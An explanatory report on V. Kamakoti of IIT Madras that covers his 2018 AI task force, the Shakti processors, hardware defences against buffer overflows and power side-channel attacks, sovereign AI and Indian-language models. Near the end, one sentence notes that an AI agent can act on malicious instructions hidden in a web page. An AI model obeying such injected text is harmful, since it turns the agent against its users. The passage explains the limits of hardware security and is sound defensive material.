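# V. Kamakoti on responsible, secure and sovereign AI for India

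## Who is V. Kamakoti, and what did his 2018 AI task force recommend?

Veezhinathan Kamakoti is an Indian computer scientist who specializes in computer architecture and hardware security. He is the Director of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras (IIT Madras), a public technical university in Chennai. He led the team that designed Shakti, a family of open-source processors, and has held national-security posts. In 2017 the government chose him to chair its first task force on artificial intelligence, which delivered a five-year plan for the country in early 2018. When he speaks about AI, it is not always obvious whether he is speaking as an engineer, as the head of a large institution or as a government adviser.

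Kamakoti came to IIT Madras as a student in 1989, joined the faculty in 2001 and became Director in January 2022. In 2026 he received the Padma Shri, India's fourth-highest civilian honour. He was still Director that August, when News Today's *IIT Madras plans MBBS, MD programmes* (2026) reported his plans for a medical college and teaching hospital. The usual term seems to be five years, based on NDTV's *IIT Patna Invites Applications For Director, Salary Rs 2.25 Lakh* (2025), which describes the contract at another IIT. If his term is the same length, it will end in January 2027 unless the government extends it.

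His standing as an expert is politically disputed, though the dispute began outside computing, when he spoke in public about the medicinal properties of cow urine in January 2025. In July 2026 Priyanka Gandhi, an opposition MP, attacked his seat on an examination reform panel during a parliamentary debate on an examinations bill. More than 200 academics defended him in an open letter. The row also prompted a Malayalam profile by Bijesh Puthumana (2026) for Manorama News, whose title sets "cow urine expert" beside "architect of Shakti". The remarks are a fair reason to check his claims outside his own field, but they have no bearing on whether his processors work.

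*Sovereign AI* means AI whose models, data, computing power or rules a country controls itself, though speakers differ on how many of these they require. If a hospital in Chennai runs an American model on its own servers, its patients' data stays in India, but the hospital depends on a foreign company for the model. Some people would call that sovereign and others would not. *Responsible AI* means designing and using AI so that it is safe, fair and explainable, and so that someone is accountable for its results. For the same hospital, the questions include whether the model reads women's scans as accurately as men's, whether a doctor can find out why it flagged a patient, and who is liable when it is wrong. The 2018 task force's report already had a chapter on responsible AI, and IIT Madras now has a Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI).

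### The task force and its brief

Nirmala Sitharaman, then commerce minister, created the Task Force on Artificial Intelligence for India's Economic Transformation in August 2017. She expected big data, computing power and AI to bring about a fourth industrial revolution centred on manufacturing, according to Business Standard's *Commerce and Industry Minister Sets up Task Force on Artificial Intelligence* (2017). The task force's terms of reference were wider. *Accelerating India's Economic Transformation*, the slides of a talk Kamakoti gave in Shimla in May 2018, lists them as finding specific applications, promoting research and education, suggesting ways to reduce AI's negative effects, and proposing elements of policy and regulation. A Swarajya article criticising the government's slow start also mentioned saving money in public administration.

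The task force had eighteen members. In *The AI Task Force Report*, a critique for the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research organisation, Hickok, Mohandas and Barooah counted eleven from AI research and industry, three civil servants, two people with finance backgrounds, one health researcher and one specialist in intellectual property law. The members listed in Analytics India Magazine's *AI Task Force Head V Kamakoti Explains Recommendations, Road Map* include researchers and executives from the large IT firms TCS and HCL, several start-up founders, professors from three of the IITs, a defence research official and India's ambassador to the disarmament conference in Geneva. One of the founders ran XLPAT, a patent-search company that the task force used as its case study of AI creating jobs.

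The task force's main idea was that India should treat AI as "a scalable problem solver" (quoted from the report in The Hans India, 2018), and not only as a way to raise growth. Kamakoti went further in an April 2018 interview with Radhika for Business Today, *Good funding can help us catch up with advanced AI world*. He described AI as a solver of social and economic problems rather than an economic booster, and said growth would follow from the problems solved. A few months earlier, he had put more emphasis on money. Sharma (2017), in *Indian task force wants to ease AI into its society*, quoted him as saying that "everything boils down to Lakshmi", the Hindu goddess of wealth, whom he wanted Saraswati, the goddess of knowledge, to help.

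The task force picked ten domains: manufacturing, financial technology, healthcare, agriculture and food processing, education, retail, aids for disabled people, the environment, national security and public utilities. Its website had listed sixteen, and Hickok and colleagues asked how the members had narrowed the list to ten. Reddy (2018) writes in *India Takes the First Step to Building an AI Vision* that the members singled out four "grand challenges" within the ten domains: manufacturing (especially in small and medium-sized firms), the quality of healthcare, farm yields and the delivery of public services.

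One example of "problem solving at scale" in Kamakoti's slides was Jann-Ki-Baat, an app he called "a very low hanging fruit". Citizens could use it to look up public works near them, check progress and send in complaints and photographs anonymously. AI would read complaints in many languages and route each to the right department.

Another was a system for spotting crowds. Telecom operators would supply the number of phones connected to each of 6,000 towers every ten minutes, or 864,000 readings a day. Software would learn the normal count for each tower on each type of day (a festival, a rainy day, the day before a holiday) and flag counts above it. In his worked example, two towers are 10 per cent above average at 11.30, two reach 25 per cent an hour later, and the map then shows the crowd moving across the city. The feed contains counts and no names, which limits the intrusion. But the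 same tool could be used for flood relief or for policing a protest, and the slides don't cover who could use it or under what law.

Sovereignty, by contrast, was barely a theme. The slides list "indigenous assets" that could help, such as Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system, and India's own satellite navigation. G. S. Madhusudan, a member of the task force and a senior adviser at IIT Madras, told Sharma that AI was inherently collaborative and would be accessible to everyone, and that it was "really childish" to see it as a weapon or a way to stand apart from other countries.

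### The recommendations

OpenGov Asia summarised the eight recommendations, most of them with a named body to take the lead:

| Recommendation | What the task force wanted | Proposed lead |
|---|---|---|
| National Artificial Intelligence Mission (N-AIM) | One agency to coordinate AI work across government for at least five years | A new inter-ministerial body |
| Data banks, exchanges and ombudsman | Marketplaces for sharing data across industries; an official to hear grievances | IT ministry for the exchanges; commerce ministry for the rules and the ombudsman |
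| Standards | Common rules for data storage and privacy, for communication by autonomous systems such as cars, and for AI systems that have to work together | Bureau of Indian Standards |
| Enabling policies | Rules on data ownership and use; tax incentives for socially relevant AI projects | IT, commerce and finance ministries, with the ministry for each field |
| Education | Yearly targets for trained people in each domain; AI curricula from school to postgraduate level | Ministries for human resources and for skills |
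| Reskilling | An index of each state's readiness for AI; a map of the skills required | National Skill Development Corporation |
| International rule-making | An active Indian part in talks on AI governance | External affairs ministry |
| Bilateral cooperation | Joint projects and shared regulatory practice with countries such as Japan, Israel, Russia and the US | External affairs ministry and the science department |

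The task force asked for Rs 1,200 crore for the mission over five years (a crore is ten million, so 12 billion rupees, then about $185 million), or Rs 240 crore a year. Each year, Rs 50 crore would go to core activities, Rs 25 crore to each of six centres of excellence, and Rs 20 crore each to a test bed and a data integration centre. OpenGov Asia mistakenly gives the total as Rs 1.2 billion, a tenth of what the components it lists add up to. In his slides, Kamakoti described the sum as "seed money". Ministries would pay separately for projects of national importance, and private companies could add to the mission's funds.

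The mission's core activities were many and small. It would build alliances between universities, companies and ministries in eight regional clusters, and survey the country for clean, labelled data. It would fund studies to identify specific projects, such as mass screening for cataracts or machines to replace manual scavenging, the cleaning of latrines and sewers by hand. It would also run prize competitions on real data sets and send "AI yatras", or journeys, into the countryside, modelled on a society that takes classical music to young people through lecture-demonstrations.

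The centres of excellence would produce building blocks for industry in areas such as diagnostics, genomics and autonomous vehicles, and would also identify the risks of these systems and plan how to reduce them. Kamakoti's model for the centres was the RIKEN Center for Advanced Intelligence Project in Japan. At the test bed, developers would check their products against agreed measures of performance, in some fields inside a regulatory sandbox, where a firm can try out a product under a regulator's supervision before the full rules apply. The data integration centre, the vaguest item, was a pilot to develop an "autonomous AI Machine" that would take in many streams of data in real time and issue predictions to the public. Hickok and colleagues welcomed the mission as a whole but singled out this item as problematic.

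The task force ranked data as the top obstacle. Kamakoti told Radhika that India had plenty of automation but too little clean data, especially in farming and manufacturing, to interpret what its machines recorded and feed decisions back to them. The task force therefore recommended data banks and exchanges, and an ombudsman like those in banking and insurance. The commerce ministry would both write the rules on data ownership, sharing and privacy and create the office that heard complaints, an odd arrangement given that its main business is trade. Hickok and colleagues worried that a badly framed data marketplace would turn privacy into something only the better-off could afford.

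### The critics and his answers

Reviewers agreed that the report's main strength was its list of concrete fields and proposals, but disagreed about its treatment of ethics. Reddy, an analyst at the think tank Carnegie India, praised the task force for raising hard questions at all. The task force wanted explainable AI systems, audits of data sets for bias, and a public discussion of the rights and duties of autonomous machines. Datta (2018), in his Business Today column *V Kamakoti committee on Artificial Intelligence only skims the surface*, looked for detail and found the treatment of ethics, national security and even the centres of excellence shallow.

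The Centre for Internet and Society's critique is the most damaging on points of detail. Hickok and colleagues found no account of how AI could deepen bias by caste or gender, no discussion of a right to an explanation or to opt out of automated decisions, and nothing on collecting only the data a task needs. The task force did not distinguish between companies and the state, although the state has more power over citizens. It treated the Aadhaar law and a Supreme Court judgment on privacy as an adequate basis for sharing customers' data, although the Court had not yet decided whether Aadhaar was constitutional. Its only statement on liability was that certain kinds of machine would need specific arrangements. Madhusudan had asked Sharma in September 2017 who would be liable when an autonomous vehicle crashed, so the members knew of the question.

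Hickok and colleagues also pointed out that the task force had almost no members from civil society and only two women. It took suggestions from the public through its website, but that is a poor substitute for membership. The gaps in its report are roughly those a privacy lawyer or a labour organiser would have been expected to fill.

All three complained about the treatment of national security. Reddy called it "perfunctory" and supposed that the members had left the subject to a separate defence ministry task force, on which he sat. He still wanted their view of how the armed forces and private companies should work together. Hickok and colleagues wanted legal backing, oversight and human rights assessments for security uses of AI, and a privacy law before any country-wide surveillance. That objection would apply to the crowd-tracking idea on Kamakoti's slides.

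Datta said the task force should have explained how India could become a power in AI research and how to guard against AI's dangers. He allowed that these questions might have been outside its brief. But the terms of reference, as Kamakoti listed them, included both promoting research and reducing negative effects, so the omission is harder to excuse than Datta supposed.

Kamakoti did not answer these critics directly. In the April interview he repeated what he had already told Sharma, that people come first, then processes, then technology. He said that strong policies would give people the confidence to use data, but did not define those policies. He was more forthcoming on research, telling Radhika that only 5 to 10 per cent of an AI system was "core AI" and that India already had good people for that part. It lacked the systems engineering to turn the core into a working product. This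 is a reasonable view from a man who builds computers, and it explains why the task force put its money into test beds and integration. It also meant that the costing had no separate line for computing power or for training large models.

### What the government did next

The government gave the job of writing a national AI strategy to NITI Aayog, its planning body, before the task force's report was published. According to SCC Online's *Finalisation of National Artificial Intelligence Mission*, which reproduces a commerce ministry note, the task force submitted its findings on 19 January 2018. The government's most senior civil servants assigned the strategy to NITI Aayog at a meeting on 8 February. The Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser (2018) dates the published report 20 March, almost six weeks later. The finance minister, Arun Jaitley, had also announced in the 2018 Budget session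 that NITI Aayog would run a national AI programme, according to Inc42's *Indian Government Gears Up To Make AI Work For India*.

By then, the IT ministry had four AI committees of its own, and the Bureau of Indian Standards had just formed another. Reddy warned of duplication and urged NITI Aayog to build on the task force's work. When Analytics India Magazine asked Kamakoti about the overlap, he said the report was an "umbrella document" whose recommendations each ministry could apply for itself. He told Radhika that the ten domains would now expand under NITI Aayog's guidance. He had told The Hans India that the recommendations were practical and that the government could carry them out quickly, but this depended on the ministries, which were free to ignore them.

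NITI Aayog published its discussion paper, *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, on 4 June 2018. The paper focused on five sectors, compared with the task force's ten. These were healthcare, agriculture, education, smart cities and infrastructure, and transport. It left out manufacturing, which was first on Kamakoti's list, and national security. The acknowledgments credit the writing to four NITI Aayog staff, with contributions from the Wadhwani Institute for AI and others.

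The IndiaAI Mission, the government's programme for AI computing power, models, data, skills and safety, began in 2024, two years after Kamakoti's proposed five-year plan was due to end. Its five-year budget is Rs 10,371.92 crore, according to PIB, the government's press bureau. That is more than eight and a half times the Rs 1,200 crore his task force proposed, before adjusting for inflation. The two plans share a name and several aims, and IndiaAI, the government's AI portal, includes the task force in its survey of earlier policy, but this doesn't show that one led to the other. NITI Aayog's strategy and the IT ministry's committees came in between and dealt with many of the same issues, and the newer mission pays for computing power and models that the 2018 costing left out.

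## How does his hardware work bear on the security of AI?

Kamakoti researches the hardware that software runs on. This work matters for AI security when an attacker wants to steal a model, alter it or take over the computer that runs it, but it doesn't affect the quality of the model's answers. His group's security papers are about ordinary programs, so their relevance to AI is inferred from how the hardware works, except where Kamakoti draws the link himself.

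### Why a country might distrust an imported processor

A processor carries out every instruction of every program, so whoever controls it can bypass any protection in software. The buyer can't see the circuits, and testing won't reliably find a hidden one. For example, a manufacturer could add a hardware Trojan, a small malicious circuit that stays idle until one particular 64-bit number appears and then switches off the memory protection. A tester who tried a billion numbers a second would need about 585 years to try all 2^64 of them. Oman Observer's *IIT-Madras develops 'India's first microprocessor', Shakti*, a report on the 2018 launch, gives back-doors and Trojans as a reason to design and make chips in India, especially for defence, nuclear plants and government departments. Relying on foreign chips also carries the risk that a supplier may drop a product or a foreign government may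 block its sale.

An instruction set is the list of commands a processor can carry out, such as "add these two numbers". Arm owns its instruction set and charges companies that build processors around it. RISC-V is an open instruction set, which anyone may use without a licence fee. An open instruction set doesn't by itself make a processor trustworthy, because a company can still keep the processor's design secret and hide a Trojan in it.

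The Shakti team publishes its processor design. The Shakti website compares closed processor designs with the closed software that led programmers to build Linux in the 1990s. But the licence lets a company modify the design, sell the resulting chip and keep its changes private, so a customer who reads the original Shakti code may still not know what is in the product.

Other parts of the supply chain remain foreign. Shakti researchers have relied on American design software from companies including Synopsys and Xilinx. Computers built around the chips generally need imported memory. Any chip faster than a simple controller also has to be made at a foreign fabrication plant, which could in principle alter the design first.

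### The chips so far

The government dates the SHAKTI project to 2013. Menon (2019) described three classes of processor core in the slides *SHAKTI Processor Project*. They differ mainly in the number of pipeline stages, the steps into which a processor divides each instruction so that it can work on several at once. The E-class has three stages and runs small real-time operating systems of the kind found in appliances and sensors. The C-class has five stages and can run Linux. The I-class has twelve and is for desktops and servers, and Menon marked it as work in progress.

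The team has made chips only from the smaller classes:

| Chip | Year | Core | Process and plant | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risecreek | 2018 | C-class | 22 nm, Intel, Oregon | Test chip, up to 350 MHz |
| Rimo | 2018 | C-class | 180 nm, Semi-Conductor Laboratory (SCL), Chandigarh | Test chip, up to 70 MHz |
| Moushik | 2020 | E-class | 180 nm, SCL | Connected devices, 100 MHz |
| IRIS | 2025 | 64-bit Shakti core | 180 nm, SCL | Controller for space missions |

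The figure in nanometres is a label for a generation of manufacturing, and a smaller figure means a newer generation. Rimo and Risecreek show how much the manufacturing plant affects a chip's size and speed. They share a core design, but the Indian-made chip covers 144 square millimetres, compared with 16 for the American-made one, and runs at a fifth of the speed.

IRIS is the most useful of the four. The inertial systems unit of ISRO, India's space agency, proposed the chip and helped specify it. The designers gave it fault-tolerant memory and watchdog timers, which restart a computer when its program hangs. IIT Madras (2025) listed an Indian organisation for every step from design through packaging and circuit board to software, and Kamakoti said this proved that "the complete semiconductor ecosystem and expertise exists within our country". That claim is fair for a controller at 180 nm,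 a process the leading manufacturers introduced around 1999, but not for a phone or server processor. ISRO's chairman said a flight test would follow and confirm the chip's performance.

Start-ups are supposed to turn the designs into products. Analytics India Magazine's *The SHAKTI-Man of India* reports that Kamakoti mentors five companies that build on the Shakti core. He told IIT Madras that a first chip from one of them would be a commercial proof of concept. The best known is Mindgrove, whose chips include the Secure IoT S2401 and the Vision SoC V2600. Its chief executive, Shashwath TR, argued in Business Today's *India's biggest challenge isn't talent. It's the service mindset* (2026) that India is good at designing chips for other people but has too few companies that own their products. Kamakoti made a similar complaint in 2018 about missing systems engineering.

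In October 2025 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced a much larger next step, a 7 nm Shakti processor that IIT Madras would develop. It is intended for servers in finance, communications, defence and other strategic sectors, according to PIB's *Powering Next-Generation Technology* (2025). Deccan Herald (2025) reported Vaishnaw as saying that the design would be ready by 2028, and that the team would work down from 28 nm so that an Indian plant could eventually make the processor.

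That plant doesn't exist yet. India's first big commercial one, at Dholera in Gujarat, will probably produce its first wafer in 2028, Vaishnaw said in Hindustan Times' *India's first wafer from Dholera semiconductor plant likely in 2028* (2026). The most advanced process planned there is 28 nm, so a 7 nm Shakti finished on time would almost certainly have to be made abroad. Indian designers already have chips made abroad. According to an official factsheet reported in Prokerala's *India building domestic capabilities from chip design to indigenous AI models* (2026), seven chips have been fabricated, using processes as advanced as 12 nm, which no Indian plant offers.

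There is also reason to doubt the server processor's planned date. In *Building India's Processor Ecosystem*, an interview from about 2018, Hebbar expected a server-class Shakti chip in April 2019. If the new one arrives on schedule, it will be nine years late. In July 2026, Sandeep Shukla, the director of IIIT Hyderabad, called Kamakoti's role a "good case study in how long-horizon academic research reaches deployment" (IIIT Hyderabad, 2026). The space controller supports that view, but the server processor has not yet been deployed.

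### Stopping a write to the seventeenth byte

Memory safety guarantees that a program reads and writes only the memory it is allowed to use. C and C++, the languages used for most operating systems and small devices, don't provide it. If a programmer sets aside 16 bytes for a name and the program copies in 17, the last byte overwrites whatever is stored next to the name, and a skilled attacker can use that to take control. Microsoft and Google have traced about 70 per cent of the security fixes in Windows and Chrome to memory errors, according to *Area Comparison of CHERIoT and PMP in Ibex* (2025), which compares two hardware protections for a small RISC-V processor.

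Kamakoti and his colleagues have tried several remedies in hardware. The 2017 version, Shakti-T, attached a one-bit tag to every word of memory to show whether it held data or a pointer (the address of something else in memory). The processor could then reject invalid operations such as multiplying a pointer. *SHAKTI-MS*, a 2019 paper by Das, Unnithan, Kamakoti and colleagues, describes a successor that drops the tags and replaces each ordinary pointer with a 128-bit "fat pointer". This has four 32-bit fields: the address itself, a lower limit (the base), an upper limit (the bound) and a short code for checking that the memory is still in use.

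Take the 16-byte name again. The modified compiler reserves 24 bytes and puts an 8-byte random number, the cookie, in front. If the cookie starts at address 1000, the name occupies 1008 to 1023, the base is 1000 and the bound is 1024. Before every read or write the compiler inserts a new instruction, `val`, which makes the processor test whether

base ≤ address < bound.

The sixteenth byte is at 1023 and passes. The seventeenth would be at 1024, which is not below the bound, so the processor raises an exception before the write takes place.

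The cookie deals with a different error, the use of memory after the program has freed it. The fourth field of the fat pointer holds a 32-bit hash of the cookie. When the program frees the memory, it replaces the cookie with a new random number. An old pointer still carries the old hash, so `val` rejects it. If the hash spreads its values evenly, an old pointer would pass the check by chance about once in 4.3 billion tries.

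Das and colleagues tested the bounds checks on a public collection of about 1,100 small programs, some correct and some vulnerable, and wrote their own tests for the use of memory after it is freed. They report that the system caught every vulnerability "it was designed to address". Those did not include errors in programs with several threads or overflows inside a single object, which it missed. For example, if a record holds a 16-byte name followed by a flag for administrator rights, writing a seventeenth byte to the name changes the flag but stays within the record, so the processor allows it. The compiler also only warns about pointers that move backwards, and the programmer has to check them.

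The check as printed has another gap because it tests only the address where a write begins. An eight-byte write starting at 1020 would pass and run on to 1027. A few months later, *Securing the Shakti Processors* (Menon, 2019) included the width of the access in the check.

The protection made programs 13 per cent slower and 11 per cent larger on average. The extra circuitry was small (about 4,100 cells in a 55 nm process) and didn't lower the clock speed. Das and colleagues put the slowdown of an equivalent software-only method at around 116 per cent, which justifies the extra circuitry. However, the team tested only a narrow set of benchmarks, partly because their compiler couldn't build all the standard test programs.

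### Hiding a key from a power meter

A side-channel attack can recover secrets from a chip's physical behaviour, such as its power use or timing, even when the software is correct. Changing a stored bit takes a little energy, so a chip's power use varies slightly with the data it handles. In differential power analysis, the attacker records the power use many times while the chip encrypts known data. He then guesses one byte of the key, predicts how the power use would have varied if the guess were right, and checks the prediction against the recordings. AES-128, a standard cipher, has a 16-byte key, and each byte has 256 possible values. Guessing one byte at a time therefore takes 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, instead of the up to 2^128 needed to try whole keys.

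Four of Kamakoti's IIT Madras colleagues used a Shakti C-class processor to study the problem, though he was not an author. *PARAM* (Arsath, Ganesan and colleagues, 2019) first simulated the processor's 430 modules to find which ones leaked. The cache and registers leaked heavily, as expected, but so did the floating-point unit, even though the AES program used no floating-point arithmetic. The cause was the Bluespec compiler, which turns the team's high-level design into circuits. It had swapped the order of two components, so that numbers meant for one unit were copied into all of them. The circuit still calculated correctly, so it would have passed an ordinary test. Design tools can therefore introduce leaks even when nobody has tampered with them, which is a good reason to check them as well as instruction sets.

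The team fixed the swapped components. It also scrambled the data throughout the cache and registers, using a key that the processor generates, does not share and changes from time to time. The processor unscrambles the data only to calculate with it or send it back to main memory. The team scrambled the cache addresses too, because they turned out to leak more than the data did.

Arsath and colleagues loaded both designs onto a reprogrammable chip and tried to extract the AES key using oscilloscope recordings. They recovered the key from the original Shakti after 62,319 recordings, but had not recovered it from the hardened version after a million.

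They call the overhead "minimal", which is hard to accept. The design needed 73,000 logic blocks, 43 per cent more than the original's 51,000, and the maximum clock speed fell from 48 to 33 MHz. Each instruction takes the same number of cycles as before, so a program running at the maximum clock speed would take about 45 per cent longer. Menon's security slides give a loss of speed under 5 per cent, but only as a target. The arithmetic unit still leaks information, and so does any program that takes a different path depending on the key. The attack was also the basic form of the technique, so its failure after a million recordings doesn't rule out success with a more advanced form.

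### What this can protect in an AI system

A portable scanner that reads chest X-rays in a rural clinic might have a small AI model stored inside. A thief might want the model, which was expensive to train, and a saboteur might want to replace it with one that misses certain tumours. Either could get hold of the device for an afternoon.

The usual defence starts with a root of trust, an isolated part of the chip that protects the keys and checks the rest of the system. *Unleashing OpenTitan's Potential* (Ciani, Parisi and colleagues, 2024) describes one based on OpenTitan, an open-source design from outside India that also uses RISC-V. It has tamper-proof memory, circuits for encryption and support for secure boot, in which each piece of software must pass a check before it runs. In the scanner, the root of trust could check the maker's digital signature on the program and the model file,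 and stop the device from starting if either had changed. It could also hold the key that decrypts the model.

The Indian research would strengthen such a system in two ways. PARAM's scrambling would make it harder for the thief to read the decryption key from the power supply. If the saboteur sent a malformed image that overflowed a buffer in the scanner's software, Shakti-MS would stop the program before the saboteur could take it over. Stopping the scanner would still be disruptive, but much less so than letting the saboteur control it.

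Shakti-MS, as published, uses 32-bit addresses, which can reach only 4 gigabytes of memory, so it would suit the scanner's model but not a large language model. Power analysis usually requires physical access to the hardware, which is easy to get with a stolen device but much harder with a server in a guarded building.

None of this makes the model itself better. If the developers trained it mostly on men's scans and it reads women's scans badly, its signature will still be valid and the chip will still run it as written. Nor does the hardware stop a chatbot from making up a court case. An AI agent can also act on malicious instructions hidden in a web page, which the hardware doesn't flag because they arrive as ordinary text in a buffer of the right size.

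According to Outlook's *SHAKTIMAN OF INDIA* (2024), Kamakoti said he took on the Shakti project because of the need for hardware on which to build AI models within the country. The existing Shakti chips can't do that job because they are general-purpose processors. Developers train large models on accelerators, which do thousands of multiplications at once. If Risecreek finished one multiplication and one addition in every cycle, it would perform 0.7 billion operations a second. Nvidia's H100, an accelerator from 2022, is rated at nearly a thousand trillion, more than a million times as many. A server-class Shakti could manage the accelerators in a data centre, but the accelerators would still come from somewhere else.

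The government seems to see Shakti and an Indian graphics processor, the type of chip most used for AI, as separate projects. Tom's Hardware's *India targets creating homegrown GPUs within 2 years* reported that in November 2026 S. Krishnan, the IT ministry's top civil servant, set a target of about 24 months for the graphics processor. Plans to commercialise Shakti are running in parallel.

### National security and AI-enabled attacks

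Kamakoti also advises the government on security. The Centre for Responsible AI's *V. Kamakoti* page and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Veezhinathan Kamakoti* both list him as a member of the "National Security Advisory Council". This is probably the National Security Advisory Board, the panel of outside experts that advises India's National Security Council. Neither gives the dates of his term. At IIT Madras he led the creation of CyStar, a cybersecurity centre that works with government and industry on areas including the security of AI and connected devices.

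The government's response to AI-enabled attacks has focused mostly on speed. In July 2026 a junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, told parliament that AI helps attackers to scout targets, exploit flaws quickly and write convincing messages in many languages. ANI's *India fortifies cyber defences against AI-driven threats, says MoS Jitin Prasada* (2026) lists measures by CERT-In, the national computer emergency team. The team issued an advisory on frontier AI in April, a blueprint for protecting digital infrastructure in May, and guidelines in June requiring equipment makers and technology providers to use AI-assisted security testing, continuous monitoring and patch management. Ten exercises in June and July drew 1,470 people from 345 organisations.

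CERT-In wants defenders to find and patch each flaw before an attacker's AI finds it. Kamakoti's group works on the same problem in hardware. A processor that checks bounds makes many of those flaws useless to an attacker even if nobody has found them, which matters more as AI gets faster at finding them. But it only helps on new chips running recompiled software, and power stations and banks keep their equipment for years, so for now India needs the patches more. The two approaches may also converge. Menon's 2019 slides listed AI-based vulnerability assessment as future work for the group, and CERT-In now offers AI-enabled assessments of public-facing systems.

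Bounds checks and patches do little against deepfakes and phishing, because the target is a person. CERT-In issued an advisory on deepfakes in November 2024. Secure hardware could help a little if cameras signed each picture with a key that never leaves the chip. A valid signature would be evidence that the picture came from that camera and that nobody had altered it since. A missing signature would not show that a picture was fake, and someone could still get a valid signature for a fake by photographing it on a screen.

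## What does he mean by sovereign AI, and what should India build and teach?

Kamakoti measures technological sovereignty by bargaining power. In the Outlook Business interview *Education Budget Must Double Every 3 Years, Says Veezhinathan Kamakoti*, he defined sovereignty as having "at least a set of things" to negotiate with, so that India gets "equal status in terms of technology". He said developed countries gained that status by inventing technologies, patenting them and getting them into global standards. He was talking about technology in general and did not mention AI.

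Standards matter in this argument because everyone has to follow them. If a mobile network standard requires a method that an Indian company has patented, every phone maker in the world needs a licence from that company. The Indian company also needs licences from other firms, and can offer its own in exchange. Kamakoti thinks the size of India's market should help the country get such methods adopted. With a billion smartphone users, he said, "the standards must adhere to me".

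He expects start-ups to supply the inventions, and wants large companies to help by giving them small purchase orders of Rs 10 to 30 lakh (1 to 3 million rupees). IIT Madras filed 382 patents in a year, just over the one a day he set as a target in 2018. But the number of filings is a weak measure of bargaining power, because a patent only helps if somebody abroad needs it. The team behind Shakti, his best-known project, gives away its processor designs, which makes India less dependent on foreign suppliers but leaves it with nothing to trade.

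Other officials mean something closer to self-sufficiency. S. Krishnan of the IT ministry said in July 2026 that India had "no other option but to build domestic capacity" in models, data and computing infrastructure, according to The Pioneer's *Build AI, cybersecurity to tackle rising threats* (2026). But no country is fully self-sufficient in AI, as AI policy researcher Maya Sherman points out in Shaastra's *Sovereign AI*, a collection in IIT Madras's magazine. The United States relies on Taiwanese plants to make its best AI chips, and those plants rely on Dutch machines. All three countries would pass Kamakoti's test, since each has something the others need. India doesn't yet have anything in AI that other countries need, apart from its market.

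Bargaining power is less useful in an emergency. If a foreign supplier cuts off a bank's fraud-detection model, the bank needs a replacement that day, while a patent dispute takes years. Krishnan was speaking about cyber threats, where self-sufficiency in a few critical systems makes more sense than self-sufficiency across all of AI.

### The models he backs

BharatGen is a publicly funded project to build general-purpose AI models for India. Its head, Ganesh Ramakrishnan of IIT Bombay, described it in The Federal's *India's focus shifting from AI adoption to production* as a company with close to 60 full-time engineers and nine academic partners, including IIT Madras. It has more than Rs 1,235 crore from the science department and the IndiaAI Mission, which is more than Kamakoti's task force requested in 2018 for its whole national mission. Ramakrishnan called Kamakoti, who heads IIT Madras,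 a "strong champion" of the work, but Kamakoti is not one of the model's designers.

BharatGen's Param 2 model covers 22 Indian languages and has 17 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. At two bytes each, they take up 34 gigabytes, so the model fits on one Nvidia H100 accelerator, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. Ramakrishnan said the project's mandate under the IndiaAI Mission is to reach a trillion parameters. A model of that size would take up 2,000 gigabytes, so holding one copy would require 25 H100s.

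He also said that Param 2 does well against models of similar size, but he gave no scores, and he complained that existing tests represent Indian languages poorly. *BhashaBench V1* (Devane, Nauman and colleagues, 2025) calls existing benchmarks "largely Anglocentric" and presents the BharatGen team's own bilingual test of specialist Indian knowledge. The complaint is reasonable, but someone outside the team needs to evaluate the model, because the team built both the model and the test.

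Kamakoti is closer to the second project, though again he did not build the models. Bodhan AI, a centre for AI in education incubated at IIT Madras, made four Indian-language models with AI4Bharat, a research group at the institute, and released them in September 2026. The Week (2026) names Mitesh Khapra as Bodhan's principal investigator. Kamakoti's contribution to the launch was a statement as Director, calling the models a step towards "sovereign Digital Public Infrastructure for AI in Education" (Business Standard, *Bodhan AI releases open-weight Indian-language AI models for education*, 2026).

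The models are small. *Bodhan AI Releases Four Indic Models for OCR, Translation and Speech* (Sankrityayan, 2026) gives the sizes below, and Careers360 gives the language counts.

| Model | What it does | Languages | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indic-Transcribe | Turns speech into text | 27 | 1.2 billion in each of two versions |
| Indic-Translate | Translates text | 22 | 4 billion "effective" |
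| IndicOCR | Reads text from page images | 23 | 0.8 billion, plus 33 million to analyse layout |
| Indic-Speak | Turns text into speech | 23 | 3.36 billion in total |

The developers report that their speech recogniser, *Indic-Transcribe-core*, had an average word error rate of 8.53 per cent on 283,668 clips in 14 languages. Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words actually spoken. AI4Bharat's version also accepts recognised spelling variants as correct. Rates ranged from 3.51 per cent for Hindi to 13.66 per cent for Bhojpuri. Tamil, the main language of IIT Madras's home state, had a rate of 9.20 per cent, so a Tamil pupil who spoke 100 words to a tutoring app would find about nine errors in the transcript.

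These are good figures for such a small model, but the published average covers about half of the 27 languages, and AI4Bharat helped create the test. AI4Bharat and Josh Talks AI launched the Voice of India evaluation platform in August, a month before the models came out, according to Rediff's *Voice Of India Platform To Assess AI Systems For Indian Contexts* (2026).

The recogniser also builds on Canary, an open speech model from the American company Nvidia, according to the *Indic-Transcribe-core* model card. Deccan Chronicle's *IIT Madras' CoE Rolls Out Four AI Models for Indian Languages* (2026) reports that the models have open weights, so other developers can download and adapt them. Nvidia can't take back copies of Canary that India already has, but it can decide not to release the next version. The recogniser is therefore only partly sovereign by the self-sufficiency standard. It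 fits Kamakoti's definition a little better, because Nvidia might want Indian speech data and expertise in return.

### Why Indian languages cost more

A language model learns from text, and the internet has far more text in English than in Tamil or Santali. The model makes more mistakes in languages with fewer examples, especially when speakers mix languages in one sentence, as many Indians do. Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI), argues in *AI models for India* that systems need language-specific rules to understand sentences in Tamil, Hindi and other Indian languages.

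The uneven data also raises the price of queries in languages other than English. Models split text into tokens, which are common chunks of characters, and companies usually charge by the token. A tokeniser trained mostly on English has a single token for "water". The Tamil word, *thanneer*, has seven characters in Tamil script, and computers normally store each as three bytes. A tokeniser with no Tamil chunks could therefore need 21 tokens for it, one per byte. Real tokenisers have some Tamil chunks, so they need fewer. Silicon Canals puts the extra cost for people who don't use English at up to five times per query.

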